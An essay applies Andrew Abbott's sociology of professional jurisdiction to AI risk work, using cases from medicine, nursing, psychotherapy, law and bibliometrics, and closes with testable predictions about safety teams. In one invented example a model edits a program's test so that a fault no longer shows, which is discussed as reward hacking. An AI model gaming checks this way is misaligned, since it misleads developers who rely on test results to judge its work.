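# Abbott's theory of professional jurisdiction applied to AI risk work

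## Abbott's account of professional work: diagnosis, inference and treatment

The theory of professional jurisdiction is a sociological account of how expert occupations such as medicine, law and accounting come to control particular kinds of problem. The American sociologist Andrew Abbott set it out in *The System of Professions* (1988), a comparative history of professions in England, France and the United States in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. By jurisdiction he means the link between a profession and its work, in which the profession has recognised control over a kind of problem, including the right to say what is wrong, to reason about it and to act on it. The theory offers a way to approach a question that a small number of technology companies now face, which is whose problem it is when an AI model may be dangerous.

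Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their staff do AI risk work, which means identifying, assessing and reducing the harms that a model might cause. This work includes testing and alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. In testing, evaluators, who may be employees or outsiders, give a model tasks that require potentially dangerous abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and record how far it gets. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds they set in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they are supposed to apply stronger safeguards. They usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards.

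No single occupation has settled control of AI risk work. A machine-learning engineer, a security specialist, a biologist, a lawyer and a product manager may all review the same bad test result, and they will not all agree on what kind of problem it is. The engineer may see a fault in the training and the lawyer a liability. None of them needs a licence to have a view or to act on it. Abbott rejected an older school of sociology's view that an occupation without a licence was at best on its way to becoming a profession. He explains how occupations press their claims at work, in public and in law, and how they divide control of a problem or leave it vacant. That explanation rests on his account of what professional work is.

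### Against the checklist and the escalator

Mid-twentieth-century sociologists mostly studied professions by listing their traits. *Evolving academic library specialities* (Cox and Corrall, 2013), a review that applies Abbott's theory to university librarians, gives the usual items: a knowledge base, autonomy, an association, a code of ethics, and high pay and standing. Sociologists called occupations that fell short, such as nursing, teaching, social work and librarianship, "semi-professions". The method was circular, because they took their traits from medicine and law and then found that medicine and law had them. Abbott also suspected that the line between full and semi-professions mostly followed whether men or women did the job, as he wrote in *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998), an essay that began as a 1993 lecture to American librarians.

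One variant of the trait approach arranged the traits in a sequence. Harold Wilensky argued in 1964 that American occupations typically tended to become professions in five steps. People began to do the work full time, then founded a school, then an association, then won a state licence and finally wrote a code of ethics. Abbott compared this sequence to an escalator, on which an occupation need only stand and wait, and said in the lecture, "There is no escalator." Librarians had acquired schools and associations a century earlier but were no closer to full professional status. The book makes the same objection on historical grounds. As Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018) summarise it in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, models of a uniform process could not account for the varied ways in which professions had developed.

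A deeper problem with the sequence is that completing it does not stop a profession's work from changing. Medicine had every item on the list, yet Abbott told the librarians that by the early 1990s most American doctors were salaried employees of large organisations, insurers and governments set their fees, and malpractice lawyers disciplined them more than their own boards did. He gave no figures, and "most" may have been too strong for 1993, but his argument does not depend on it. If new knowledge, rival occupations or the rising cost of equipment can take work away from a fully licensed profession, then the licence cannot be what keeps work within the profession.

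Abbott also differed from sociologists nearer to him, who from the 1970s had grown more suspicious of professions and wrote about their power. Eliot Freidson, who studied medicine, focused on dominance, arguing that doctors controlled their own work and gave orders to the occupations around them. Magali Sarfatti Larson described professionalization as a project of market monopoly, in which an occupation turns scarce knowledge into income and social position. Cox and Corrall group Abbott with these critics, and he does share their view that professions fight for advantage. But he started from the work and from the several occupations that wanted it, including the ones that lost. Dominance and monopoly are results that an occupation may or may not achieve, and a history written around them tends to follow one winner at a time.

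### Why abstraction and not a licence

Abbott deliberately defines professions loosely, as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2013), a study of Dutch nurses and doctors, adopts this definition unchanged. The word "somewhat" leaves open how abstract the knowledge must be, because Abbott thought the answer varied with time and place. It has to be abstract enough to compete with the knowledge of neighbouring occupations.

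Abstraction here means general knowledge from which people can derive practical techniques. Abbott illustrates it by contrasting car mechanics with doctors. Mechanics are experts who apply what they know to one car after another, but they control only a body of technique, while the general theory of engines belongs to engineering. If mechanics had also held that theory, and had used it to claim the repair of every internal combustion engine, including those in boats and generators, Abbott would have called them a profession. Doctors did make this kind of claim. They used a general idea of disease to redescribe heavy drinking, obesity and extreme restlessness in children as medical disorders, and treating these conditions became, at least in part, medical work.

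*The professions as an object of study* (2008), a commentary on the book, reproduces the passage in which Abbott contrasts abstraction with licences and ethics codes. Any occupation can get a licence or a code. Beauticians, for example, have obtained licences, and estate agents have written codes. But neither lets an occupation redefine a problem, defend it against intruders or take over a new one.

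One may object that this makes Abbott's claim true by definition. Furness (2019), in a review also titled *The system of professions*, quotes Abbott's statement that his theory of how professions develop creates his definition of what they are, and reads him as saying that an occupation is a profession if and only if it can abstract its knowledge in this way. On that reading, the claim that professions expand through abstraction would not be a discovery, because an occupation that failed to do so would not count as a profession. Abbott had criticised the trait theorists for similar circular reasoning. The problem is less damaging to his theory because its interesting claims concern particular cases, such as whether doctors gained control of drinking problems by calling them a disease and whether another group could have stopped them. Historical evidence could have contradicted him on both.

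### The two sides of a task

Abbott regarded professional tasks as human problems that people think an expert can help with, and he held that each has an objective and a subjective side. The objective side consists of what an occupation cannot change by redefining the problem, such as facts of nature, the behaviour of a technology or the way a large organisation works. Alcohol, for example, damages the liver however drinking is described. The subjective side consists of the qualities a problem gains from how an occupation defines it. Clergy once treated habitual drunkenness as a sin, the police treated it as an offence and doctors came to treat it as an illness. Each definition implies a different remedy and a different person to administer it.

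A definition that is "subjective" in this sense is one occupation's definition, but it need not be arbitrary and may be well supported by evidence. The subjective side is still the part that rivals can attack. Jappe and colleagues cite one of Abbott's examples, in which psychiatrists entered the territory of criminal law by claiming to know more than lawyers about the categories that lawyers used to classify crimes and assign responsibility. The psychiatrists proposed to change what a crime could be, and therefore who was competent to deal with one, although the crimes themselves had not changed.

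### Diagnosis, inference and treatment in one patient

Occupations build the subjective side of a task as they do it. Abbott divided this work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it). The medical terms are a metaphor and apply to lawyers and architects too, but the scheme is easiest to follow in medicine. For example, an eighty-year-old woman has fallen twice in her kitchen. She has diabetes and takes tablets for high blood pressure.

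Diagnosis has two steps. In the first, which Abbott called colligation, the doctor assembles a picture of the case according to the profession's rules about what counts as evidence. Both falls happened just after the woman got up from a chair, so the doctor measures her blood pressure while she is sitting and again after she stands. She also mentions that her daughter wants her to sell the house. The doctor leaves this out of the picture, though it may matter to the woman more than anything else in the conversation. In the second step, classification, the doctor turns "I keep falling over" into a medical problem by matching the picture to a category that medicine recognises. If the upper blood-pressure reading drops by 20 points or more within three minutes of standing, the category is postural hypotension.

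The choice of which facts to collect already shapes the problem, even though the steps look neutral. An occupational therapist who visited the kitchen might have noted the lighting and the height of the chair, and would have arrived at a different problem. Jutel (2021), in *Uncertainty and the inconvenient facts of diagnosis*, uses Abbott's scheme to explain why diagnosis matters so much to doctors. It is medicine's main tool of classification, and it determines treatment and prognosis. A patient who fits no category is therefore an embarrassment to a field that defines itself by its diagnoses, and Jutel describes how doctors may respond by locating the trouble in the patient's mind.

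Professionals use inference when the path from diagnosis to treatment is unclear. Postural hypotension has several possible causes. The woman's tablets may be too strong, she may be drinking too little, or diabetes may have damaged the nerves that help to regulate her blood pressure. The doctor can reason by exclusion, first reducing the dose and measuring again after two weeks. If the pressure still drops, the doctor rules out the dose and turns to the next possible cause.

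Other experts have to reason by construction instead, which means thinking through a whole chain of actions and consequences before taking the first step. Abbott's example was the military tactician, who must imagine the enemy's replies before committing any troops. A surgeon planning a difficult operation is in a similar position. The choice between exclusion and construction depends largely on whether the expert will have a chance to correct a first mistake. Exclusion suits the woman in the kitchen because a wrong guess about the tablets does little harm and shows up within weeks.

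Treatment brings the result back to the client, here as a lower dose, more water and advice to stand up slowly. Treatments have their own classification, which does not match the diagnostic one because quite different complaints can lead to the same prescription. The client also has to accept the treatment. If another doctor once told the woman that her tablets would prevent a stroke, she may refuse to reduce them, and a practitioner who cannot persuade her may lose her to one who can.

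Abbott argued that an occupation's control over a problem also depends on how easily outcomes can be measured. The woman's family can count her falls, which makes the doctor's success visible but also lets outsiders judge the doctor without the doctor's help. When nobody can tell whether a treatment worked, clients have little reason to prefer one occupation's treatment to another's. Control is most secure between these two extremes.

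Real work does not follow this order. Reducing the tablets was both a treatment and a test of what was wrong, and Abbott noted that doctors often diagnose by treating. In his chapter on professional work, Abbott discussed treatment before inference because diagnosis and treatment are the points at which the expert deals with the client. Diagnosis brings information in, and treatment sends instructions out. Inference happens between them, within the profession's own knowledge, where the client usually cannot follow.

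### Too routine or too obscure

Abbott thought that an occupation's hold on a task is at risk when the task requires too little inference or too much. When a diagnosis leads straight to a treatment, anyone who knows the rule linking them can apply it. Outsiders begin to wonder whether an expert's judgements rest on any knowledge if every case calls for one that the expert cannot explain.

Kroezen and colleagues sharpen this idea with a concept from two French sociologists, Jamous and Peloille. Their ratio of indetermination to technicality compares the part of a job that can't be reduced to rules with the part that workers can write down as rules and hand to someone else. Prescribing from a guideline is mostly technical, while prescribing for a frail old person with several illnesses is mostly indeterminate. Kroezen and colleagues remark that Abbott wrote little about the form that professional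 knowledge takes. That is a bit unfair, given his discussion of inference, but the ratio does make the idea easier to apply.

They applied it to a dispute over whether Dutch nurses should be able to prescribe medicines, a task long reserved for doctors. The evidence was 34 documents and thirteen interviews with nursing associations, medical associations and other interested bodies. The nurses' associations stressed that nurses were already prescribing in practice, though illegally, which made the task look ordinary and teachable. They also argued that prescribing would do justice to nurses' skill and expertise, a claim to judgement and therefore to status. The doctors' associations at first held that prescribing required medical knowledge and should stay with doctors. Later they shrewdly conceded that nurses might prescribe in routine cases, which kept for doctors the part of the task that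 can't be reduced to rules.

In 2013, Dutch law was introducing the same division for nurses specialising in diabetes, lung disease and cancer. They would be allowed to prescribe a limited range of medicines, within set protocols, after a doctor had made the diagnosis. For the woman in the kitchen, this would mean that a diabetes nurse could renew or adjust certain medicines, while the doctor would still determine why she was falling. Nurse specialists with a master's degree received wider powers for a five-year trial period. Kroezen and colleagues did not try to measure whether either side's arguments had succeeded, so the study cannot show that the doctors' change of approach produced the law. It does show that both professions acted as though Abbott were right about where the value of a task lies.

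### What academic knowledge is for

Most established professions include academics as well as practitioners, and Abbott distinguished sharply between what the two groups know. A doctor's working knowledge leads from complaints, such as an old patient's fall, to categories. A physiology textbook starts with the reflexes that keep blood pressure steady and then explains what goes wrong when they fail. The textbook's arrangement is more logical but less immediately useful in a consulting room. According to Jappe and colleagues, academic knowledge has three uses in Abbott's theory. It lends practitioners legitimacy by tying their work to values such as rationality and progress, gives students something to learn, and produces new kinds of diagnosis, inference and treatment.

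Abbott thought that the public wrongly assumes impressive theory leads directly to effective practice, and that much of the value of academic knowledge to a profession is therefore symbolic. If he is right, an occupation might have plenty of research behind it and still lack authority because the research didn't impress the people who mattered.

Jappe and colleagues found something close to this in bibliometrics, the use of citation counts to assess research. Universities and funding bodies increasingly want such assessments, and a research field exists to improve them. The team collected 169 new measures of citation impact proposed between 1972 and 2016 and mapped citations between organisations in the field. Organisations at the edge of the network had contributed as many influential measures as those at the core, and newcomers made up a declining but still large share of contributors.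 The h-index, which overtook all the other measures in citations, came from an outsider. If the field had firm control over its own standards, influential proposals should have come mainly from a core of established specialists.

The researchers concluded that the field lacked what the sociologist Richard Whitley called reputational control, the ability of specialists to decide what counts as competent work and who deserves credit for it. There was no recognised body of experts to say which measures were sound, so the companies that own the citation databases decided which ones to offer, and those became the standard in practice. Citation networks are an indirect way to observe authority, and the study explains the weakness of the academic field better than it explains the rise of the companies. The case is still awkward for anyone who equates knowledge with control, because the specialists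 had plenty of abstract knowledge but a data supplier set the terms of its use.

### What this means for AI risk work

Abbott's 1998 essay mentions artificial intelligence only as a source of new methods and new competitors for librarians, and he did not write about frontier AI developers. Applying diagnosis, inference and treatment to AI risk work therefore extends his theory, as an invented case illustrates.

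Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a faulty program, and the model changes the program's test so that the fault no longer shows. The altered file is the objective side of the problem. A software engineer might examine how the test was set up and classify the problem as a badly protected test. An alignment researcher might look at other facts, such as whether the model described its change honestly, and classify the problem as a sign that the model pursues a good score over what its users want. The engineer's treatment would be to lock the file. The researcher's might be to retrain the model, monitor it more closely or delay its release.

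Both can reason by exclusion while the model stays in the laboratory, because they can lock the file, run the task again and see what happens. Exclusion works poorly for harms that would be severe and hard to reverse after release. For those harms, the researcher has to argue by construction, from a small incident to what a more capable model might do with more at stake, and colleagues may find the chain of reasoning too long to trust. AI risk work thus has both weaknesses Abbott described. Some of its tests are routine enough for anyone to run, and some of its gravest conclusions rest on inferences that outsiders find hard to check.

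AI risk work has no licence, but that does not by itself rule it out as professional work in Abbott's sense. Abbott counted librarianship and engineering as "federated" professions, loose collections of groups that do different jobs with a common orientation and accept one another's credentials. Many engineers, for example, have physics degrees. Federated professions give up strict control of entry, and with it some clarity about their identity, but can absorb new specialities quickly in return. People who came to AI risk work from computer science, biology or law would fit that pattern well enough.

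Exclusivity is a harder condition to meet. The 1988 definition requires it, but the federated professions of the later essay have given up any monopoly of service, so Abbott must have come to regard it as a matter of degree. At one point in the essay he calls both professions and semi-professions simply "expert occupations finding work to do". Read broadly, that phrase would cover almost any skilled group, and the theory would become too broad to explain much. A more useful reading requires at least that an identifiable group can claim a certain kind of problem as its own and have colleagues act as if the claim were true. If any engineer on a product team may classify the altered test, and nobody thinks it odd when the alignment researcher is not consulted, then people are doing risk work but no occupation has jurisdiction over it.

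Cox and Corrall suspect that Abbott's stress on competition reflects the 1980s, and that organisations have since come to value collaboration more. The same doubt applies here, since the engineer and the researcher may well see themselves as partners. Abbott's theory does allow two occupations to share a task, and partners can do much of their work without deciding whose description is correct. But they have to decide once the descriptions call for different actions, such as locking a file, which takes an afternoon, or delaying a release, which costs money.

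The remaining condition is effective abstraction. The idea of alignment could help AI risk staff as the idea of disease helped doctors, by grouping events that other people would treat separately as bugs, complaints and security breaches. This depends on other people accepting the grouping. Furness takes a warning from Abbott that an occupation is open to attack if it cannot agree on its own name or basic vocabulary, and adds that the theory is more useful for identifying where a dispute will start than for predicting who will win it.

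The bibliometric case suggests that a research literature full of new tests would not by itself give AI risk staff authority over what the results mean. Citation specialists did not gain that authority from having 169 measures. A developer's risk staff are in one respect worse placed than those specialists were, because the company that employs them also owns the model and chooses which tests to rely on.

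## How professions win and divide control: Abbott's arenas and the case of personal problems

An occupation that can explain a problem in its own terms still needs other people to let it act on that explanation. In the tenth chapter of *The System of Professions*, Abbott follows one long attempt to get that permission, for treating the sleeplessness, marital quarrels, low spirits and vague dread that Americans now take to a therapist. In the 1870s few people thought of these as a single kind of problem, but a century later several professions made a living from treating them. By then the clergy, whose claim had once been as good as anyone's, did a small part of the work, mostly using other people's theories.

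### How unhappiness changed hands

If a shopkeeper in 1875 could not sleep, quarreled with his wife and had lost interest in his shop, his minister would have listened and prayed with him, but mainly for the good of his soul. In *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life* (1980), an article that became part of the chapter, Abbott found that early pastoral theory treated such troubles as aids to salvation. Insomnia might bring a man back to God, but the minister did not claim to know its cause or cure.

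Neurologists offered a medical explanation for personal problems. In 1869 George Beard, a New York doctor, began to publicise "neurasthenia", an exhaustion of the nervous system that he blamed on the pace of modern life. The diagnosis covered tiredness, headaches, sleeplessness and worry, so a shopkeeper with these complaints now had a disease. Silas Weir Mitchell, who had treated nerve injuries in the Civil War, offered a "rest cure" of weeks in bed, isolation, heavy feeding and massage. But neurologists could find no physical sign of exhausted nerves, and critics suspected that much of the cure came from the doctor's personal influence over the patient. These weaknesses left an opening for anyone with a better theory of the mind.

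Psychiatrists, by contrast, came to cases like the shopkeeper's from more severe ones, having mostly run asylums in the nineteenth century. In the early twentieth century, Adolf Meyer and his followers redescribed mental illness as a failure to adjust to one's circumstances. On that view, the shopkeeper and the asylum patient differed only in degree, and a psychiatrist who treated small troubles early might prevent insanity later. Abbott calls this a gradient argument: the group that controls the extreme cases claims the mild ones as their early stages. Freud's ideas, which spread in America after he lectured there in 1909, offered a fuller account of ordinary unhappiness and a treatment that consisted of talk.

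The clergy did try to take part. In 1906 Elwood Worcester, the rector of Emmanuel Church in Boston, opened a clinic where ministers counselled nervous patients after doctors had examined them. Other churches copied it, and many doctors attacked it. From 1925 Anton Boisen, a chaplain, trained theology students on the wards of a Massachusetts mental hospital. By then some pastoral writers wanted to interpret and manage everyday problems directly, but Abbott found that psychiatry had inspired their theories. In his view, the clergy gave way mainly because they had no rival account of what was wrong with the shopkeeper, so when they did seek the work they had to rely on psychiatry's ideas to claim it.

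Psychotherapists, many of whom had no medical degree, were the last group to gain control over personal problems. *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) draws on Abbott's chapter to describe how psychologists entered the field. They began by giving mental tests, a modest service that psychiatrists could tolerate. From the universities, they then argued for a larger role in diagnosis and treatment, and eventually won payment from insurers and government recognition as independent providers. Psychiatrists had written of patients who needed a doctor, but in 1942 the psychologist Carl Rogers helped redefine the problem by writing of "clients" who needed a skilled listener. Psychiatrists meanwhile turned increasingly to drugs, and by the 1980s some were willing to refer most problems of living to therapists without medical training.

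Furness cites psychotherapists and clergy as a case in which one profession seized another's territory. Abbott's evidence on America from 1875 to 1935 suggests that "seized" is too strong. Professionals other than the clergy already handled many everyday problems in the nineteenth century, and psychiatry remained tiny until after the Second World War, so few people can have switched from a minister to a psychiatrist. Abbott allowed that psychiatrists might have inherited the clergy's role "at some deep functional level", but objected to treating that as a description of what had happened. For much of the period the professions were competing over a problem that they were still putting together, and people who work on the risks of AI models are in much the same position.

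### Work, public opinion and law

Abbott distinguishes three arenas in which groups claim control of a problem, and the claim differs in each. In the workplace, a group claims particular tasks, such as seeing the patient first or signing the discharge form. Colleagues and managers judge the claim, and they can change their minds within months if somebody resigns or the waiting list grows.

A group tells the public that it has the right to define a problem and that its members are the proper people to call when the problem occurs. Beard and Meyer both made such claims when they told newspaper readers and schoolteachers what nervousness was. The public image of a profession changes over decades and can persist long after it stops being accurate. Nnona remarks that people still picture a doctor or lawyer as someone who practises alone, although many now work in large organisations.

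A group also has to appeal to whatever its audience respects at the time. Christopher Langdell, who reformed legal education at Harvard in the late nineteenth century, presented law as a science when science had the most prestige. Nnona sees the same motive in the professional firms that relaxed their dress codes during the internet boom.

In the legal arena, a profession claims formal rights, which can include a monopoly of certain work, a protected title or payment from public funds. Legislators, judges and government agencies decide these claims, usually after years of argument, though a single statute can then change everyone's rights on the same day. In his later work on linked ecologies, Abbott treated politics as a competition in its own right and no longer just as an audience for professions.

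Nnona argues that a challenger usually begins in the workplace, then turns to public opinion and finally to the law. The workplace is the easiest arena to enter unnoticed. A campaign in the press or the legislature would alert the profession that holds the work before the challenger could show any ability to do it. Psychologists roughly followed this order, moving from testing to the universities to the insurers. The order is a challenger's best strategy, but not a necessary sequence. Governments sometimes begin with a statute and hope that workplace practice will follow, as happened in Swedish hospitals.

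### Why boundaries blur at work

Claims in public and in law need clear boundaries, because a statute has to specify who may prescribe and a newspaper reader wants to know whom to call. On a hospital ward at night, though, the work goes to whoever is present and able to do it. Nnona cites a 1986 estimate by a research office of the United States Congress that nurses could perform 60 to 80 per cent of basic health care, a figure that no public account of medicine and nursing would have suggested.

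Abbott calls one cause of this workplace assimilation, the spread of a profession's practical knowledge to colleagues outside it. In *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, a study of how nurses learn to blur the line between nursing and medicine, Johannessen (2018) describes it as learning a craft version of another profession's knowledge on the job. People who learn this way know what to do next without necessarily knowing the theory behind it. A nurse who has watched doctors treat a hundred chest infections can often recognise the next one and name the usual drug, but may not be able to explain why the drug fails in one patient in twenty.

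Abbott saw such blurring himself during his years as a young sociologist at Manteno State Hospital, a large public mental hospital in Illinois, which he describes in the preface to his book. Such a hospital employs psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, nurses and ward attendants, and formally each group has its own duties. On the ward, an attendant with fifteen years' experience may know better than a newly arrived doctor which patient is about to become violent and what will calm him, so the attendant may already have decided what the order should be before the doctor signs it.

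Assimilation mostly transfers technique, so it does not automatically transfer authority. The doctor can still say that the attendant does not know why the patient calmed down, and outsiders, who rarely see the ward, will keep believing that doctors run it. That belief can differ from the actual division of work on the ward for a long time.

Formal agreements between professions do not necessarily bring them together, as Abbott found in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), a study of lawyers. Between 1937 and 1944, American lawyers made national agreements with collection agencies, trust companies, estate agents, accountants and others about who could do which work. Lawyers counted these agreements among their chief achievements, but Abbott gave them little attention because they dealt largely with public and legal claims and "really had little to do with workplace reality".

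### Six ways to share a problem

A settlement is a working division of control between groups. In the simplest kind, one group has full control. It diagnoses problems, reasons about them and acts on them, and it can keep others out. American lawyers have full control over representing clients in the higher courts. According to Nnona, accountants may appear in the tax court but not in the courts above it.

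In subordination, one group does part of the work under another's authority. Nursing is the standard example. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, read Abbott as saying that nurses are subordinate because they lost a power struggle with doctors. The continuing effect of that defeat varies by country. Sweden and Germany have almost the same number of nurses per doctor, 2.9 and 3.0, but Swedish nurses have considerable autonomy, while German nurses work under doctors' authority.

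Dutch neurosurgery had a similar beginning. In the 1930s neurologists opened surgical wards inside their own clinics and expected to decide who needed an operation. *A Disputed Hegemony* (Lutters, 2024) describes how this arrangement came under strain in Utrecht. In December 1939 the neurosurgeon Cornelis Lenshoek asked the hospital to make his ward an autonomous department, arguing that one person should be responsible for both the diagnosis and the operation. The head of the clinic, Willem Sillevis Smitt, answered that a neurologist should decide when surgery was needed, and complained that Lenshoek was keeping patients who turned out not to need an operation. Both men understood that whoever made the diagnosis would control the patient. Later, new diagnostic techniques that required surgery helped neurosurgeons claim diagnosis as well.

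Two groups may instead divide the labour, each controlling a part of the task that the other cannot do without, as surgeons and anaesthetists do in an operation. Waring and Martin (2025), in *Muscling in and Making Space*, studied attempts by geriatricians, who specialise in the medical care of old people, to join them. The researchers interviewed staff connected with nine British hospitals, including two where the attempt had failed. Geriatricians gained work by showing that they could reduce risks for frail patients. This work was mainly before and after the operation, where surgeons and anaesthetists were glad to give up tasks they valued less, so the geriatricians' role grew without much threat to anyone else's core work.

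A group has intellectual control when it keeps authority over the theory while others do much of the practice. In the mid-twentieth century, American psychiatrists had roughly this relationship with the psychologists and social workers who practised psychotherapy using psychoanalytic ideas. This arrangement is unstable because people who practise every day may develop their own theories, as Rogers did.

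Advisory control is weaker still, because the adviser may interpret or comment on another group's decisions but cannot overrule them. The clergy eventually received an advisory role in mental health. Pattison recalls in *Problems and Possibilities of Interprofessional Cooperation* that the difficulties between clergy and mental health professionals in the 1940s and 1950s were mostly conceptual. When community mental health centres began to employ clergy, their role had to be defined. Kempson's *Qualifications of Clergy Staff Members in Community Mental Health Programs* describes the job as that of a religious specialist who conducts services, offers pastoral counselling and serves as a consultant to the centre's staff. As a consultant, the specialist may influence a patient's treatment but does not decide it.

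Finally, groups can do similar work for different types of client. In Utrecht, Lenshoek could treat first- and second-class patients independently, while third-class patients came under the neurologist, who also wanted them for teaching. This division gave the surgeon a private income and the university a supply of cases, but it had no basis in medical theory. The hospital restated the rule in a written instruction in 1940, but neither man accepted it in practice.

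A challenging profession can also get its start by serving clients whom the established profession neglects. English physicians once concentrated on the middle and upper classes, while apothecaries and surgeons treated many of the people the physicians ignored. According to Nnona, the apothecaries and surgeons had won a share of medicine as a whole by the end of the nineteenth century.

### When work appears or somebody leaves

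Abbott calls professions a system because a settlement between two of them affects the others. Psychiatrists who left the asylums for private offices competed with neurologists for nervous patients, and neurologists came to concentrate on physical diseases of the brain and nerves. The psychiatrists' departure also left the remaining asylum staff with more of the daily care of chronic patients. A historian who studied only psychiatry could describe the move as progress and miss its effects on neurologists and asylum staff.

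A disturbance is an event that creates work, destroys it or weakens the group that holds it. New technology, a new law or the growth of large organisations can each do this. A disturbance may produce a vacancy, a problem that no group firmly controls. When Congress introduced a federal income tax in the early twentieth century, lawyers, accountants and specialised tax agents all took up the new work. They settled into separate niches and continued to compete where those niches met.

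One vacancy can also lead to another. In May 1940 Amsterdam's neurosurgeon, Ignaz Oljenick, fled just before the German invasion, and the neurology clinic there recruited Lenshoek from Utrecht. Utrecht then faced the closure of its own neurosurgery ward, because the country had hardly any trained neurosurgeons. Vacant posts like these are easier to see than vacant jurisdictions, since everyone knew that Amsterdam had no neurosurgeon. It is much harder to tell whether everyday unhappiness was vacant in 1870 or only looks vacant because somebody later claimed it. Calling a problem vacant only after a newcomer has taken it explains very little, so the term is most useful when there is evidence that people at the time disagreed about whose problem it was.

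A profession can also lose work to competitors that are not professions. In 1892 the president of the Law Society in England complained that London merchants, tired of the delay and cost of the High Court, were taking their disputes to arbitrators of their own choosing. Abbott found little sign that lawyers fought back, and concluded that work can leave a profession without any visible conflict. When he compared complaints about unqualified practice in England and two American states, he was surprised to find that American lawyers competed chiefly with business corporations and English lawyers with the state. An AI developer may likewise be a competitor of its risk staff as well as their employer, because it can take a decision away from them without giving it to another profession.

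### Accountants at the lawyers' door

Accountants' attempt to enter American legal practice culminated after Abbott's book appeared, so it provides a later test of his three arenas. Nnona starts with tax, where corporations increasingly bought advice through their chief financial officers, who were often accountants themselves. These officers came to hire accounting firms for most tax questions and lawyers only for selected purposes. In those offices, accountants had won control of nearly all tax work except high-level litigation.

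That exception worried accountants because, by the gradient argument, lawyers might one day use their hold on litigation, the most extreme kind of tax work, to reclaim tax advice. Accounting firms responded by hiring lawyers in large numbers. One estimate is that the five largest firms had about 5,000 lawyers by 2000. The firms called them "consultants" to avoid trouble over who was practising law. The hiring also showed clients that an accounting firm could now do much legal work.

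In public, the accountants spoke of efficiency and choice, and several consumer groups supported them. In law, they had mixed results. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to protect accountants' working papers as it protected lawyers'. Congress later gave communications with tax advisers limited confidentiality, which does not apply in criminal cases. The larger goal was to let lawyers and other professionals form partnerships. An American Bar Association rule effectively prevented this by forbidding lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers. A commission that the association set up in 1998 recommended changing the rule, but its House of Delegates rejected the recommendation in July 2000.

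The events fit Nnona's order of arenas well, though he chose the order before telling the story. They also show that a group can control work in practice and still fail to win the legal right to it. Accounting firms had the clients, the staff and even the lawyers, but could not change a rule that lawyers wrote. Then in late 2001 the accounting scandal at Enron, an energy company, damaged the reputation of the whole accounting profession, and the campaign subsided. Nnona describes the campaign as in some sense a historical inevitability, which seems to claim too much. The theory can explain why accountants wanted legal work and where they pressed for it, but it did not predict the Enron scandal.

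### Swedish laws and Swedish doctors

In Sweden the legal change came first. A 1983 law allowed people who were not doctors to take administrative responsibility for hospitals and clinics, and a 1997 law allowed them to become clinical managers, who directly manage doctors and other staff. In *Managers' perceptions of the manager role in relation to physicians*, von Knorring, de Rijk and Alexanderson (2010) used Abbott's theory to study what had happened in the workplace. They approached the chief executives of all 20 county councils, the regional bodies that provide Swedish health care, and interviewed 18 of them, including seven doctors, for about 45 minutes each.

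The researchers asked the executives for their views on managing doctors. About half of the executives' statements described doctors without mentioning management. They said doctors had high status, knew little about the health system and did what they wanted. When the executives did describe management, they mostly spoke of special measures for doctors. They held separate meetings because doctors would not attend the ordinary ones, and they repeatedly argued with doctors about their duties. One council offered each doctor 1,000 euros to attend a training activity. Many executives also relied on managers who were doctors themselves, or on a respected colleague who might persuade the rest.

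Von Knorring and her colleagues conclude that these measures gave managers some day-to-day control but weakened their role over time. Every extra payment for an ordinary duty implied that managers could not simply require it. They interpret the two laws as attempts to reduce doctors' autonomy and say the attempts failed.

The evidence for that failure is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The team interviewed no practising doctors and had no interviews from before 1983 for comparison, and the executives managed doctors only through other managers. Some executives also reported that doctors felt "over managed". A Spanish study that the team cites found that doctors and managers each thought the other group had more power. Still, these were the most senior managers in Swedish health care, interviewed more than twenty years after the first law, so they should have been the first to report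 firm control if the laws had given it to managers.

### Predictions for AI risk work

Schönfelder and Nilsen object that Abbott's concept of jurisdiction lacks testable parameters. Abbott made no forecasts about AI developers, but his theory, together with the later cases, implies some expectations about them. Each can be stated so that evidence could count against it.

Risk staff without public or legal support are likely to end up with a subordinate or advisory settlement, whatever their job titles. Managers are likely to follow their advice when it is easy to follow and override it when it would delay a profitable product. This prediction would be wrong if such staff repeatedly stopped releases on their own authority, over the objections of product managers.

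When a company closes a safety team, or the team's leaders resign, we would expect neighbouring groups to take over the parts of its work that they can describe in their own terms. Security staff might take on the tests for break-ins, and product staff might take on complaints from users. No group would take over the rest. This expectation would be wrong if the same work continued unchanged under new people.

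Outside experts, such as doctors or biologists, face the same difficulty as the clergy. If a developer consults them but requires them to report their findings in its own measures, Abbott's account suggests they will remain consultants. They are more likely to gain influence if they define the harm in a way that engineers cannot replace with a score. By the gradient argument, specialists in the most extreme dangers could also gain influence by using those dangers to claim authority over milder ones. If an expert group gained a deciding role while using only the developer's categories, that would be hard to reconcile with Abbott's account of the clergy.

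Abbott's account of assimilation implies that engineers who work beside risk staff will learn a practical version of testing, and automated tools may speed this up. Specialists would then keep only the cases that need interpretation, and AI systems that can interpret results would weaken their claim to those too. If companies kept reserving routine tests for specialists long after others could run them, assimilation would matter less than Abbott thought.

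Outside evaluators cannot easily follow the order Nnona describes, because a developer controls access to the workplace where they would have to prove themselves. They may have to begin with public opinion or the law. The Swedish study suggests that a law on who may audit a developer would change titles and paperwork well before it changed who decides on a release. If a developer began to cancel or delay releases because of auditors' findings soon after such a law took effect, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

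## Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

In the late 2010s, large technology companies began hiring people to find and reduce the ethical and social harms of their AI products, such as a recruitment tool marking women down or a chatbot producing racist abuse. Companies usually call this work responsible AI. The people who do it need no licence, and no statute reserves the work for them. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool would be unlikely to know to ask for one of them.

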